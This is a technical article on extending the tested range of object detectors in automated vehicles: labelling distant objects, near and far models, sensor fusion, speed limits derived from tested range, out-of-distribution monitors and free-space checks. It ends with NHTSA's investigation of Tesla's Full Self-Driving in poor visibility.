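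Staged tests on a track use the real sensor, and satellite positioning gives the true distance even where the lidar returns nothing. The tester can also repeat a run and change only the light or the rain. But staging can alter the result. Jiang's team wrapped their dummy in a plastic poncho to keep it dry, noticed that the poncho made it easier to see, and then used it in the dry runs too. This kept the comparison between rain and dry weather fair, but the detection distances may be longer than they would be for a pedestrian in ordinary dark clothes.

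The number of different objects limits what a staged test can prove. If a team places 29 different cars at 118 m at night, one at a time, and gets a stable detection every time, it can claim at least 90% recall with 95% confidence, but only for similar cars on roads like the test track.

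## Extending the range a detector has learned

If a detector fails because its training data lacked examples, the developer can add labels, find a substitute for them or train a separate model for long range. If it fails because information was lost, the detector needs a different architecture or the vehicle needs better sensors.

### Labelling more distant objects

Labelling distant objects is the most direct remedy and makes the fewest assumptions. Annotators normally fit a 3D box to an object's lidar points, but with the lidar described earlier, the rear of a car returns about 22 points at 100 m and six at 200 m. Yang and colleagues describe labelling such objects as ill-posed, noisy and time-consuming. KITTI's annotators drew only 2D boxes around the most distant objects because those objects had too few lidar points.

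A lidar with a longer range extends this limit. Ghilotti and colleagues used a truck with seven lidars that measure up to 400 m and record how fast each point is approaching or receding. These speeds help separate the few points on a moving car from those on the road and barriers around it.

Annotators can also use later frames to label earlier ones. As the vehicle approaches a parked car, the car shows up with hundreds of points, so annotators can measure it there and carry the box back to earlier frames. For a moving car, they have to assume how it moves. Ghilotti's team fitted each labelled track to a simple model in which the vehicle moves along its heading, and filled short gaps by interpolation. If an object has a 2D box but no 3D label, their software searches for a 3D box that stands on the road surface and matches the object's outline in the camera images.

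Label errors grow with distance at different rates. A misalignment between camera and lidar shifts a label sideways in proportion to distance. Ghilotti and colleagues set a limit of 0.015°, which shifts a label by 5 cm at 200 m, while 0.1° would shift it by 35 cm. The error in a distance calculated from the height of a 2D box grows faster, with the square of the distance.

*Telescope* (Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the distance to an object beyond lidar range from the height of its bounding box and the average height of its class. This overestimates the distance to a car that is less tall than average. The estimates are accurate enough to sort objects into wide distance bands, as the paper does, but a 3D detector trained on them would learn the same errors.

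A second camera with a longer lens can supply 2D labels for distant objects. In *Distant Vehicle Detection Using Radar and Vision*, a study from 2019, a detector finds cars in the long-lens image, and software copies the boxes into the image of a wide-angle camera mounted next to it. The software doesn't need to know how far away a car is. Ignoring the small gap between the cameras shifts a box by

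ε = f × b / d

pixels, where b is the gap and f is the focal length of the wide-angle camera. With a gap of 3.2 cm and a focal length of 625 pixels, the shift is 1 pixel at 20 m and 0.2 pixels at 100 m, so this error shrinks with distance. But the method only labels cars in the narrow area that both cameras see, and it leaves out any car the detector misses in the long-lens image.

### Learning distances from 2D boxes

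LR3D, the method developed by Yang and colleagues, needs 2D boxes at all distances but 3D boxes only for near objects. It suits a camera-based detector whose images show distant objects clearly. If an object has a fixed size s and orientation o, its distance d determines the size of its box in the image, b. LR3D learns the reverse relation,

d = g(b | s, o).

A car seen from the side has a wider 2D box than the same car seen from behind at the same distance, so the relation between box size and distance differs between objects. LR3D handles this with two networks. The first takes an object's image features, which reflect its size and orientation, and outputs the weights of the second, a very small network that computes distance from the width and height of the object's 2D box. Training uses near objects, whose distances are known. On the road, a 2D detector trained on boxes at all distances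 finds the object, and the small network converts its box into a distance.

If the 3D labels stop at 40 m, however, the small network never trains on boxes as small as those of cars at 80 m. Yang's team solve this with projection augmentation. They take a labelled near car, pick a new distance at random and calculate the box the car would have there. For example, a car with a box 90 pixels wide and 76 high at 40 m would have a box 45 pixels wide and 38 high at 80 m. The small network then also trains on this smaller box, paired with the distance of 80 m. The image stays the same.

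On KITTI, FCOS3D scored 4.9 beyond 40 m when trained without distant 3D labels and 38.2 when trained with them. LR3D, which adds the two networks to FCOS3D, scored 26.5 without projection augmentation and 36.2 with it. LR3D scored 32.5 when it used the same small network for every object, so most of the recovery comes from the general relation between box size and distance.

Copy-paste augmentation cuts near cars out of the training images, shrinks them and pastes them where distant cars would be. Yang and colleagues report that this caused a large drop in performance, though they give no score. They attribute the drop to the edited images looking unnatural.

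LR3D can also produce training labels for other detectors. It runs on the training images, and its high-confidence 3D boxes for distant objects serve as pseudo-labels alongside the real labels for near ones.

| Detector | Near 3D labels only | With LR3D pseudo-labels | All 3D labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImVoxelNet | 4.4 | 26.9 | 26.2 |
| CaDDN | 5.5 | 20.9 | 19.3 |
| MonoFlex | 8.4 | 35.8 | 40.6 |
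| GUPNet | 17.6 | 26.4 | 26.7 |
| DID-M3D | 24.2 | 39.0 | 38.9 |

*Long-range detection scores in % for cars beyond 40 m on KITTI, from Yang and colleagues.*

Four of the five detectors did about as well with pseudo-labels as with real ones. This is strong evidence that the detectors mainly lacked examples of distant cars labeled with 3D boxes.

The recovery was weaker farther out. On nuScenes, LR3D scored 16.1 between 40 and 51.2 m, almost the same as FCOS3D with all labels (16.4). Beyond 51.2 m it scored 6.4, compared with 11.3 for FCOS3D. Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Possible reasons are that errors in small boxes matter more at longer distances and that nuScenes has ten classes of very different sizes, while the KITTI test covers only cars. KITTI's single score for everything beyond 40 m could also hide a similar decline.

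LR3D assumes that the camera's focal length is known and that the network can estimate an object's real size from its appearance. If the network mistakes a 1.1 m tall child for a 1.7 m tall adult, it places a child 60 m away at 93 m, and the vehicle brakes too late. A partly hidden object can cause the same error. If a barrier hides the lower third of a car and the box covers only the visible part, a network that relies on the box's height overestimates the distance by half.

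### Separate models for near and far objects

A developer who already has some distant labels can give them more influence in training. *Towards Long-Range 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* does this for lidar detectors on Argoverse 2, where about 86% of the labelled objects are within 100 m and only 0.4% are between 200 and 250 m. The study multiplies the loss for each object by

w = N / (n × B),

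where N is the total number of labels, n is the number in the object's distance band and B is the number of bands. With five bands of 50 m, the weight is 0.36 in the nearest band and 52 in the farthest. A label in the farthest band therefore counts 145 times as much as one in the nearest, even if it is wrong.

The study then trained one model on objects within 100 m and another, with weighted losses, on objects between 50 and 250 m. On the road, the first would report objects within 100 m and the second those farther away. The table compares this pair with a single model and with virtual points, which add camera information to the lidar data.

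| Method | 0–50 m | 50–100 m | 100–150 m | 150–200 m | 200–250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 89.0% | 61.7% | 29.2% | 13.9% | 3.6% |
| Near and far models | 89.0% | 62.5% | 30.0% | 15.6% | 3.4% |
| Single model with virtual points | 89.0% | 66.0% | 39.2% | 23.2% | 6.0% |

*AP for vehicles on Argoverse 2, from *Towards Long-Range 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*.*

The pair of models gained less than two points in every band. Training the far model only on more distant objects made it worse, because too few labels remained. The far network trained by Engels and colleagues gained more, probably because they divided their data at a much shorter distance, which left both networks with plenty of examples. Separate models therefore suit a dataset with many labels on both sides of the dividing distance.

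The handover between the models can also lose objects. If a car is at 100 m, and the near model places it at 101 m while the far model places it at 99 m, each box falls outside its model's range and the car goes undetected. Letting both models report objects in an overlapping zone avoids this, but the software then has to remove duplicates. As Engels's results showed, the two models' confidence scores may not be comparable.

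Running two models also takes more computing time than running one. *An Empirical Analysis of Range for 3D Object Detection* (2023) saves some of that time by running the far model only on every second frame. At ten frames per second, a tracker that needs three detections to confirm an object then takes at least 0.4 s instead of 0.2 s. At 130 km/h the vehicle travels 7 m in the extra 0.2 s, which raises the required range from 118 m to 125 m.

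### Combining cameras with lidar or radar

Virtual points fill in the sparse lidar data on distant objects. An image network outlines each object, and software picks random pixels inside the outline. Each pixel gets the distance of the lidar point closest to it in the image and becomes an extra point in the 3D data. In the Argoverse 2 tests, this method raised average precision by about 10 points between 100 and 150 m and by 9 points between 150 and 200 m.

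The method depends on precise alignment between the camera and lidar. A half-degree misalignment shifts the lidar points by 1.7 m at a distance of 200 m. That is about the width of a car, so virtual points on a car may get the distance of whatever is behind or beside it. An object with no lidar points nearby gets no virtual points.

*DeepFusion* (2022) combines features extracted from camera and lidar data. This improved accuracy over lidar alone by 6.6% beyond 50 m but by only 1.5% within 30 m, probably because lidar already shows near objects well.

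To extend a lidar detector's range, a camera must propose objects itself or contribute data before the detector outputs its boxes. *CLOCs-R* (2026) points out that SECOND, a common lidar detector, misses many distant cars that have fewer than ten lidar points on them. A method that uses the camera only to rescore the lidar detector's boxes cannot recover these cars, because they have no boxes to rescore.

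Radar is an option for vehicles without a long-range lidar. However, *Horizon3D* (2026) reports that existing long-range methods for combining sensors rely on accurate lidar measurements and are hard to adapt to radar, whose data is much sparser and noisier. *QSRadar* (2026) adds that distant objects return fewer radar points and move farther between frames, so it is harder to fill in the missing points by combining frames.

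### Architectures for long range

Many detectors store their features on an overhead grid, and extending the grid to cover a longer range usually requires more cells or larger ones. Ghilotti's team had to fit a 250 × 250 m area into a 200 × 200 grid for one driving model. Each cell was 1.25 m wide, so an average car was only about one and a half cells wide.

Sparse architectures avoid this by storing features only for occupied places. The sparse camera and lidar model by Palladin and colleagues reached 52.6% mAP up to 250 m, compared with 41.6% for the best existing method they tested. About 3 of these 11 points came from pretraining the model to predict future lidar scans in unlabelled recordings, which are much cheaper than labelled ones. The scores are not broken down by distance, and the training set had about 195,000 labelled cars but only 2,448 people, so the results are weak evidence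 of how well the model detects pedestrians at long range.

SpotNet, by Foucard and colleagues, works in the camera image and uses lidar points projected into it as anchors. For each point, the network predicts whether the point lies on an object and how far it is from the object's centre. The lidar measures the distance, so the network only has to learn an offset of a few metres, which is much the same for a car at 100 m as for one at 400 m. Computing time does not grow with range, because the image stays the same size.

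| Detector | 100–200 m | 200–300 m | 300–400 m | 400–500 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterNet | 61.1% | 26.5% | 13.2% | 7.6% |
| LaserNet++ | 43.1% | 29.3% | 24.6% | 28.7% |
| SpotNet, 2-megapixel images | 71.7% | 66.8% | 62.9% | 55.5% |
| SpotNet, 8-megapixel images | 72.3% | 72.4% | 70.7% | 65.5% |

*AP for vehicles, from Foucard and colleagues.*

These scores require an IoU of only 0.1 as seen from above, so a box of the right size around a 4.5 m car can be up to 3.7 m too near or too far. CenterNet had the same camera and lidar data but had to estimate the whole distance. Between 400 and 500 m, it scored 46.4% in another test that required a good match in the image but allowed a distance error of 10%, compared with 7.6% here. It evidently found many of the distant vehicles but placed them at the wrong distance.

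Foucard's team trained SpotNet only on 2-megapixel images. In an 8-megapixel image, every object is twice as wide and twice as high in pixels, so a car at 400 m looks as large as one at 200 m in the training images. To keep the data consistent, the team halve the lidar distances before the network runs and double them afterwards. Like the scale channels described earlier, this makes an unfamiliar distance look like a familiar one. The method raised AP from 2.6% to 12.5% for pedestrians and cyclists between 400 and 500 m, where labels were scarce.

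With the same post-processing, adding hand-drawn 2D labels to the 3D labels in training also raised vehicle AP between 400 and 500 m from 29.3% to 42.3%.

SpotNet cannot detect an object that returns no lidar points, even if the camera shows it clearly. Foucard and colleagues note that lidar can largely fail to detect black cars. They used private data from Aurora, the trucking company where they work, so other researchers cannot easily check the results.

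### Longer lenses and magnified images

A telephoto lens helps when a vehicle's cameras capture too few pixels on distant objects. It narrows the view, so the vehicle still needs a wider camera for near objects.

Telephoto cameras can also measure distance by comparing two views. *Depth Sensing Beyond LiDAR Range* (2020) uses them for distances beyond 200 m. If the cameras are a distance b apart, an error of one pixel between the two views changes the estimated distance by about

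d² / (f × b).

Estimating distance with two cameras uses the earlier formula for estimating it from an object's height, but with the gap between the cameras in place of the height. The developer knows this gap exactly, so the method also works for objects of unfamiliar size. With cameras 1.57 m apart, as on Ghilotti's truck, a one-pixel change in an object's shift between the two images changes the estimated distance at 200 m by about 13 m if the focal length is 2,000 pixels, and by about 3 m if it is 8,000.

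Two cameras used to estimate distance must stay precisely aligned. Turning one sideways by 0.01° shifts its image by a third of a pixel at a focal length of 2,000 pixels, which changes the distance estimate at 200 m by more than 4 m. In TruckDrive, the average depth error between 150 and 250 m was 20 m for the best model using two cameras and 28 m for the best model using one, both too large for deciding when to brake.

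If the camera captures enough detail but the software shrinks the image, the developer can run the detector on full-resolution crops. *Bio-Inspired Foveated Technique for Augmented-Range Vehicle Detection Using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) took crops along the car's planned path and raised average precision for vehicles from 29.5% to 63.2%. A distant vehicle outside the crops, such as one about to merge from a side road, does not benefit.

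Telescope magnifies part of the image instead of cropping it. A network uses a small version of the image to predict where the distant objects are, then stretches that region. With the settings Ewen and colleagues chose, objects at the centre of the region become up to twice as wide and high. If the network predicts the wrong region, distant objects elsewhere stay small.

Telescope's 2D mAP beyond 250 m was 32.6%, compared with 18.5% for the best existing method. Most of this gain came from a training technique in which the network learns to correct deliberately distorted boxes, which raised the mAP at that range from 17% to 29%. The magnification added only 3 or 4 points.

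### Testing near range again

Changes that help at long range can make a detector worse at short range. Telescope's magnification lowered mAP within 50 m from 69% to 61%, while mAP over all distances stayed at 50%. A developer who looked only at the overall score and the score beyond 250 m would miss the loss. The paper's introduction says Telescope improves detection at all distances, which is true compared with other detectors but not with the same model without magnification.

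Yang and colleagues found smaller losses. On nuScenes, LR3D scored 28.5 within 40 m, compared with 29.9 for FCOS3D trained without distant 3D labels. Extending BEVFormer-S's map lowered its score within 40 m from 38.3 to 37.4, even when it was trained with all labels. Differences this small may be due to chance, but there are good reasons to expect some loss. Near and far objects share the same network parameters, so training that improves detection of one can worsen detection of the other. Larger grid cells blur pedestrians who are close together, and heavy weights on distant labels reduce the influence of near ones.

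Some published results do not cover near range. Foucard and colleagues tested SpotNet only beyond 100 m, because most nearer objects lie outside the view of its long-range camera. A vehicle using SpotNet would need another detector for near objects, and the developer would have to test the handover between the two.

The developer therefore has to repeat the test at every distance after any change to the labels, model, camera or image size. Even if the old model found 299 pedestrians within 20 m without a miss, the new one has to do the same before the developer can claim 99% recall at that distance.

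## Restricting the vehicle to the tested range and monitoring it on the road

Even after retraining, a detector's tested range may be shorter than the range the vehicle needs at full speed. The developer can then make the vehicle drive more slowly. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives the highest speed at which the vehicle can still stop within a tested range R:

v = √(a²t² + 2aR) − at.

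If the detector has been tested out to 80 m and the vehicle takes 0.5 s to react, the vehicle can travel at up to about 108 km/h on a dry road and 84 km/h on a wet one and still stop before hitting a stationary obstacle.

| Tested range | Speed limit, dry road (7 m/s²) | Speed limit, wet road (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 73 km/h | 57 km/h |
| 60 m | 92 km/h | 72 km/h |
| 80 m | 108 km/h | 84 km/h |
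| 100 m | 122 km/h | 94 km/h |
| 120 m | 135 km/h | 104 km/h |

*Reaction time 0.5 s, stationary obstacle, no safety margin, rounded down.*

Halving the tested range from 80 to 40 m lowers the speed limit on a dry road by only about a third, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The limits in the table are too high for a real vehicle. If the tracker needs 0.2 s to confirm an object, the limits for 80 m fall to 104 and 81 km/h. If the detector sometimes places boxes 5 m too far away, the developer should also subtract 5 m from the range, which lowers the dry-road limit by about another 4 km/h.

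The formula has to use the shortest tested range among all the classes of object that could be in the lane. Suppose a detector has a tested range of 118 m for cars, but its test set contains no pedestrians at night beyond 60 m. On a dry road at night, the vehicle should then drive no faster than 92 km/h wherever someone might be standing next to a broken-down car.

On a road without a central barrier, oncoming traffic lowers the maximum safe speed much further. If an oncoming car drives at the same speed and does not react, the vehicle must detect it at least 2vt + 1.5v²/a away to stop before the two meet, where v is the speed, t is the vehicle's reaction time and a is its braking deceleration. With a tested range of 80 m, the vehicle can drive at only 61 km/h on a dry road.

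Limiting the vehicle to a low speed can create a new danger. On a motorway where other traffic travels at 130 km/h, a vehicle limited to 84 km/h is an obstacle. The developer may do better to exclude motorways in rain from the operational design domain than to let the vehicle drive on them that slowly.

### Rain, darkness and fog

Rain lowers the speed limit because the tyres grip less and because the detector may find objects later. In a track test by Jiang and colleagues, the detector Grounding DINO reliably detected a car up to an average distance of 93 m in dry daylight, 87 m in rain by day and 30 m in rain at night without streetlights. If these were tested ranges, the speed limits would be 117, 88 and 49 km/h, but one car on one test track is far too little to establish a tested range.

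The longer braking distance causes nearly all of the drop from 117 to 88 km/h, since the limit would be 91 km/h with wet tyres and an unchanged range of 93 m. The detector causes all of the further drop to 49 km/h at night. A developer who adjusted only the braking distance for rain would therefore let the vehicle drive at 91 km/h on a wet night, when it can stop in time only from 49 km/h or less.

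Each combination of conditions needs its own tested range, measured under those conditions. If nobody has tested the detector in fog at night, the formula has no value for R, and the vehicle should not drive then.

The vehicle also has to identify the conditions it is in. It can detect darkness with a clock and a light sensor, and can reasonably assume the road is wet whenever the wipers are running. Fog is harder because it can begin within a few hundred metres. A vehicle doing 108 km/h on a dry road might enter a fog bank that cuts its detection range from 80 m to 40 m. Slowing gently to the new limit of 73 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes almost 5 s and 123 m. If the vehicle detects a stationary car 40 m ahead at the start of that stretch, it hits the car at 85 km/h.

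### Monitors that flag unfamiliar input

A speed limit protects against shortcomings that the developer has measured. To guard against others, a vehicle can carry a safety monitor, which checks the detector during driving and triggers a response such as slowing down. Ferreira and colleagues consider simplicity key to such monitors, since a monitor has to be more reliable than the system it checks.

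The simplest monitor is a confidence threshold, which rejects an output if the classifier's highest class probability is too low. Correct outputs tend to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, but standard networks can also produce high probabilities on unfamiliar input.

*Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (Sikar and Garcez, 2022) describes several monitors, including ODIN, which divides the raw class scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. With raw scores of 6, 2 and 1, the top class has a probability of 97.6% at T = 1 and 44% at T = 10. The ranking of the classes stays the same, but probabilities that were all close to 100% spread out, so a threshold can separate them better. ODIN also alters each input slightly. Choosing T and the size of this alteration requires examples of unfamiliar data, which the developer may not have.

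Other monitors measure how far an input lies from the training data in feature space. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account that some features vary more than others. For each class c, the developer computes the mean μ_c and the covariance matrix Σ_c of the features z over the training examples. The distance of a new input from that class is

D_c(z) = √((z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c)).

If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, an input 5 units from the mean in the first feature has a distance of 5. An input 5 units from the mean in the second has a distance of only 0.5, because such values were common in training. The monitor raises an alarm if the distance to the nearest class exceeds a threshold.

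A reconstruction-error monitor uses an autoencoder trained on the same images as the detector. For each new image x, the monitor computes the error ‖x − x′‖², where x′ is the autoencoder's reconstruction. This error is usually larger for images unlike the training data. SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, uses this type of monitor. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Hell and colleagues in which two other methods worked better than an autoencoder in simulated driving scenes.

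A fourth kind of monitor compares the outputs of different sensors. If the radar measures something solid 70 m ahead and the camera detector outputs no box there, at least one of them is wrong. Unlike the other three, this monitor requires no information about the training data.

Monitors check so many frames that even a low error rate produces many false alarms. At ten frames a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames raises about 360 false alarms an hour. If one frame in a thousand is dangerous and the monitor flags 90% of those, it also raises about 32 correct alarms an hour, which is 8% of the total. Requiring several alarms in a row removes some of the false ones, but fewer than it would if consecutive frames were less similar.

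Ferreira's team argue that developers should judge a monitor by how many wrong outputs it catches, not by how well it recognises unfamiliar data.

### What it costs to reject unfamiliar pixels

Henriksson and colleagues measured how much a Mahalanobis monitor helps when a network is used on roads and with cameras it was not trained on. They tested three segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. All three were trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes mostly from German cities. For each class, they collected up to a million correctly classified training pixels and represented each pixel by the network's 19 output probabilities. They then ran the networks on other datasets and rejected pixels whose Mahalanobis distance from the predicted class was too large.

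They defined risk as 1 − IoU, computed over the remaining pixels. As an example, they required the risk to be at most 15% and at least half of the pixels to remain.

| Test data | PSPNet: risk without monitor | PSPNet: pixels rejected | DeepLab: risk without monitor | DeepLab: pixels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation set | 17.5% | 0.8% | 19.1% | 1.3% |
| KITTI-360, validation set | 27.2% | 13.8% | 25.3% | 6.5% |
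| A2D2 | 40.6% | 99.7% | 31.2% | 57.3% |
| BDD100K, United States | 53.1% | 99.9% | 42.6% | 99.4% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 54.9% | 99.8% | 42.7% | 99.9% |

*Share of pixels rejected to bring the risk down to 15%, for two of the three networks, calculated from the results of Henriksson and colleagues. DeepLab is the version with a ResNet-101 backbone.*

On KITTI-360, recorded in another German city, the monitor cut DeepLab's risk from 25% to 15% by rejecting one pixel in fifteen. On the American images of BDD100K, it had to reject more than 99% of the image, which left too little for a vehicle to drive by. When the monitor had to keep half of the pixels, the best network's risk on BDD100K was still 28.6%.

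Henriksson's team conclude that the monitor can drastically reduce risk even on unseen datasets. The table supports this for KITTI-360 but hardly for BDD100K, where the monitor got worse along with the networks. The area under the ROC curve measures how well a score separates correct pixels from wrong ones, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.88 to 0.89 on the Cityscapes validation set, but 0.61 to 0.73 on the American images and as low as 0.54 on those from Israel. For PSPNet, stricter rejection sometimes raised the risk, because the monitor removed more correct pixels than wrong ones.

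The results would probably be worse on the road, because the team tried 60 thresholds on each image, spread between that image's smallest and largest distance, and they acknowledge that a vehicle could not do this while driving. However, part of the measured risk is unrelated to danger. For example, A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes, and some BDD100K cameras do not face straight ahead.

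The monitor could still be useful as an alarm for a whole region or camera. If it suddenly rejects most of the image in a new country, the vehicle has left the conditions it was trained for, and the developer can remove that country from the operational design domain until there is data from it. Henriksson and colleagues point out that rejecting a single pixel doesn't remove the risk. A rejection marks the prediction as uncertain, and the vehicle still has to respond by driving more cautiously.

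### Objects that produce no box

Many monitors for detectors score each detected box, for example by its confidence or by how far its features are from the training data. Such a monitor cannot flag an object for which the detector outputs no box. If a detector has learned to treat cars beyond 40 m as background, it outputs no box for a car at 70 m, and the planner receives neither a detection nor a warning.

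Keeping low-scoring boxes for the monitor can help when only some of the distant cars in the training data were labeled. The detector may then score distant cars at about 0.3, which is too low for the planner to use but high enough to make the vehicle slow down a little. If none of the distant cars were labeled, a threshold low enough to keep their boxes would also let through many false ones.

A monitor on a segmentation network can check the output at every pixel, even where a detector would draw no box. But if the network confidently classifies a distant car as road, the 19 class probabilities for those pixels look like those for real road. Henriksson's monitor compares these probabilities, so it would accept the pixels.

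Some monitors assess the whole image, so they do not depend on boxes either. Chen and Wang (2025) built one for their master's thesis with Volvo Cars, *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*. It used features from the hidden layers of a YOLOv5 detector to measure how much each image differed from the training images. In the CARLA simulator, the detector generally performed worse on images that differed more. The monitor also singled out unrelated pictures, such as photographs of animals. Chen and Wang did not test it on a real road.

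Sikar and Garcez brightened or darkened the camera images that a neural network used to steer a simulated car, and measured how much each image's histogram of pixel values still overlapped with that of a normal image. Steering became unsafe when they brightened every pixel by somewhere between 40 and 80 steps out of 255, and they propose that the system give up control beyond a limit of this kind. A stopped car 70 m away changes an image far less. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, its rear fills about 51 × 43 pixels, or 0.1% of an image of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, so a histogram comparison can easily miss it.

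Two pairs of ordinary frames from the same simulated road had histogram overlaps of only 0.83 and 0.80. Adding a car at 70 m to an otherwise unchanged frame alters at most 0.1% of the pixels, so the overlap stays at 0.999 or above. Any threshold low enough to accept ordinary frames would therefore miss the car. Monitors that use learned features or reconstruction error might be more sensitive than a histogram, but they also reduce the whole image to one number, and a distant car contributes very little to it.

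Whole-image monitors are better suited to fog, glare, darkness and dirt on the lens, which change most of the image at once. They can trigger the lower speed limit for those conditions, but they can't recognize when the object detector has just missed a car on a clear day.

### Finding unfamiliar objects at a distance

Another approach is to train a network to mark the pixels of anything on the road that it does not recognise. Maag, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested such a network at different distances in *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval of Out of Distribution*. The network was trained on street scenes from Cityscapes and on pictures of unrelated objects. For the unrelated objects, it had to spread its probability evenly over the classes instead of choosing one. On the road, it flags pixels where the probabilities are similarly spread out.

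The team filmed 20 videos in which a camera approached objects such as bags, balls and scooters from 20 m away, and simulated 26 more with objects including dogs, canoes and traffic cones.

| Distance | Real videos, average precision | Simulated videos, average precision | Simulated videos, F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 m | 82.5% | 54.6% | 14.4% |
| 4–8 m | 57.4% | 71.1% | 46.6% |
| 8–12 m | 45.8% | 55.6% | 45.1% |
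| 12–16 m | 31.6% | 38.7% | 37.1% |
| 16–20 m | 24.3% | 23.2% | 30.7% |
| 20–40 m | not tested | 22.2% | 30.7% |
| 40–65 m | not tested | 1.7% | 10.3% |

*From Maag and colleagues. Average precision counts pixels. The F1 score counts whole objects, combining missed and false ones, after a second model has removed likely false alarms.*

The fall in average precision from 71.1% to 1.7% overstates how much worse the network became at recognising unfamiliar objects, because precision also depends on how many object pixels there are to find. When Maag and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor found 95% of the object pixels, it wrongly flagged 1.3% of the other road pixels at 4 to 8 m and only 2.35% at 40 to 65 m.

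For a vehicle, however, even a false-positive rate of 2.35% is high. If the road fills a third of a 1,920 × 1,080 image, about 16,000 road pixels are wrongly flagged. A box half a metre wide and high at 50 m covers only 400 pixels with the 2,000-pixel focal length, so there are about 40 false pixels for every pixel of the box. The F1 score, which is closer to what a planner needs, also falls to less than a quarter of its best value.

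A monitor has to flag an object while the vehicle still has room to stop. A car doing 50 km/h needs 21 m to stop, and if the monitor first flags an object at 12 m, the car hits it at 40 km/h. The warning therefore has to come in the bands beyond 20 m, and at motorway speeds it would have to come beyond the last band in the table. Maag's team write that near objects matter most because they are the more immediate hazard, but this applies to objects the vehicle has already failed to avoid.

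This test also used unfamiliar kinds of objects, whereas a detector with too short a training range misses ordinary cars. The test therefore does not show whether a network trained on nearby cars would mark a distant one as unfamiliar, classify it correctly, or mistake it for road.

### Checking that the road is free

With a free-space check, the vehicle looks for evidence that the road is empty up to its stopping distance, instead of assuming the road is empty wherever the detector outputs no box. Ferreira and colleagues describe a simple version for a factory robot, whose monitor compares the braking distance with the distance to whatever its laser hits. The laser can detect an object without recognising it, so detection doesn't depend on whether the training data included similar objects.

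On the road, a lidar can do something similar by checking for returns from the road surface. If a lidar is mounted 2 m above an empty road and its scan rows are 0.18° apart, neighbouring rows hit the surface 2.5 m apart at 40 m and 10 m apart at 80 m. A car 1.5 m high at 80 m blocks about six rows. Their light reflects off the car's rear or, if the car is black and absorbs it, does not return at all. Either result shows that the road there may not be free. A piece of lost cargo 20 cm high at the same distance blocks less than one row and may go unnoticed.

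The check is limited because the road is hard to measure far away. At 80 m the beam meets the surface at an angle of 1.4°, so little light comes back, and a wet road reflects most of the light forwards. A vehicle that needed returns from the road out to 111 m might rarely reach 130 km/h. Ferreira's team also object that a laser can't distinguish a pedestrian from a vehicle driving ahead, and that a car that stopped for everything it sensed would be too cautious to be useful. Measuring the object's speed partly answers this objection, because a vehicle driving ahead is moving, unlike most obstacles.

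A segmentation network can also mark free space by labeling the road in camera images. But if it was trained on the same images as the detector, the two may fail together, so a free-space check is most useful when it uses a direct measurement.

Radar measures distance and relative speed directly and works in fog, glare and darkness, so it can reveal a car that the camera detector missed. Its main difficulty is a stopped car, which approaches at the same speed as the signs, bridges and guardrails around it. The radar has to distinguish them by direction, and an error of 1° shifts a return sideways by 1.4 m at 80 m. A vehicle that braked for every such return would often brake unnecessarily. A milder response, such as slowing down until the camera has a clearer view, is less disruptive when nothing is in the way.

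A second sensor helps less if it tends to miss the same objects as the first. If the camera and the radar each miss 10% of cars at some distance, independently of each other, 1% of cars are missed by both. If the radar instead misses half of the cars that the camera misses, 5% are missed by both. The developer has to measure this overlap on cars that the camera missed, which again requires labelled distant objects.

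To brake for an overturned truck, a vehicle only has to detect that something large is standing in its lane, and radar or lidar can often do that. Ferreira and colleagues write that backup sensors cannot deal with familiar objects in unfamiliar forms like this, which is right about recognising the truck but often not about braking for it.

The vehicle can also record the distance at which its detection of each car became stable. If that distance is normally about 90 m on open road but was around 50 m for the last ten cars, the detector's range has probably shrunk, whatever the reason, and the vehicle should slow down to match. This method only works when there is other traffic. It also leaves out any object the detector never found, so it can supplement the other checks but not replace them.

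### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

A US investigation of Tesla shows what can happen when the detector and the monitor fail in the same conditions. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies entirely on cameras to steer, accelerate and brake, and the driver has to supervise it at all times. A degradation detection system is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

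NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA set out to assess whether FSD could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately, whether there had been similar crashes, and what Tesla had changed since.

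NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the case had grown to 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents. NHTSA lists one death and one injury among them. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which relays a Reuters report, counts two injury crashes besides the fatal one, probably because the agency's table lists two "injury incidents", one of which is the fatal crash. The agency was also checking whether six more crashes were related.

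Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's findings on both the monitor and the detection of other vehicles. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

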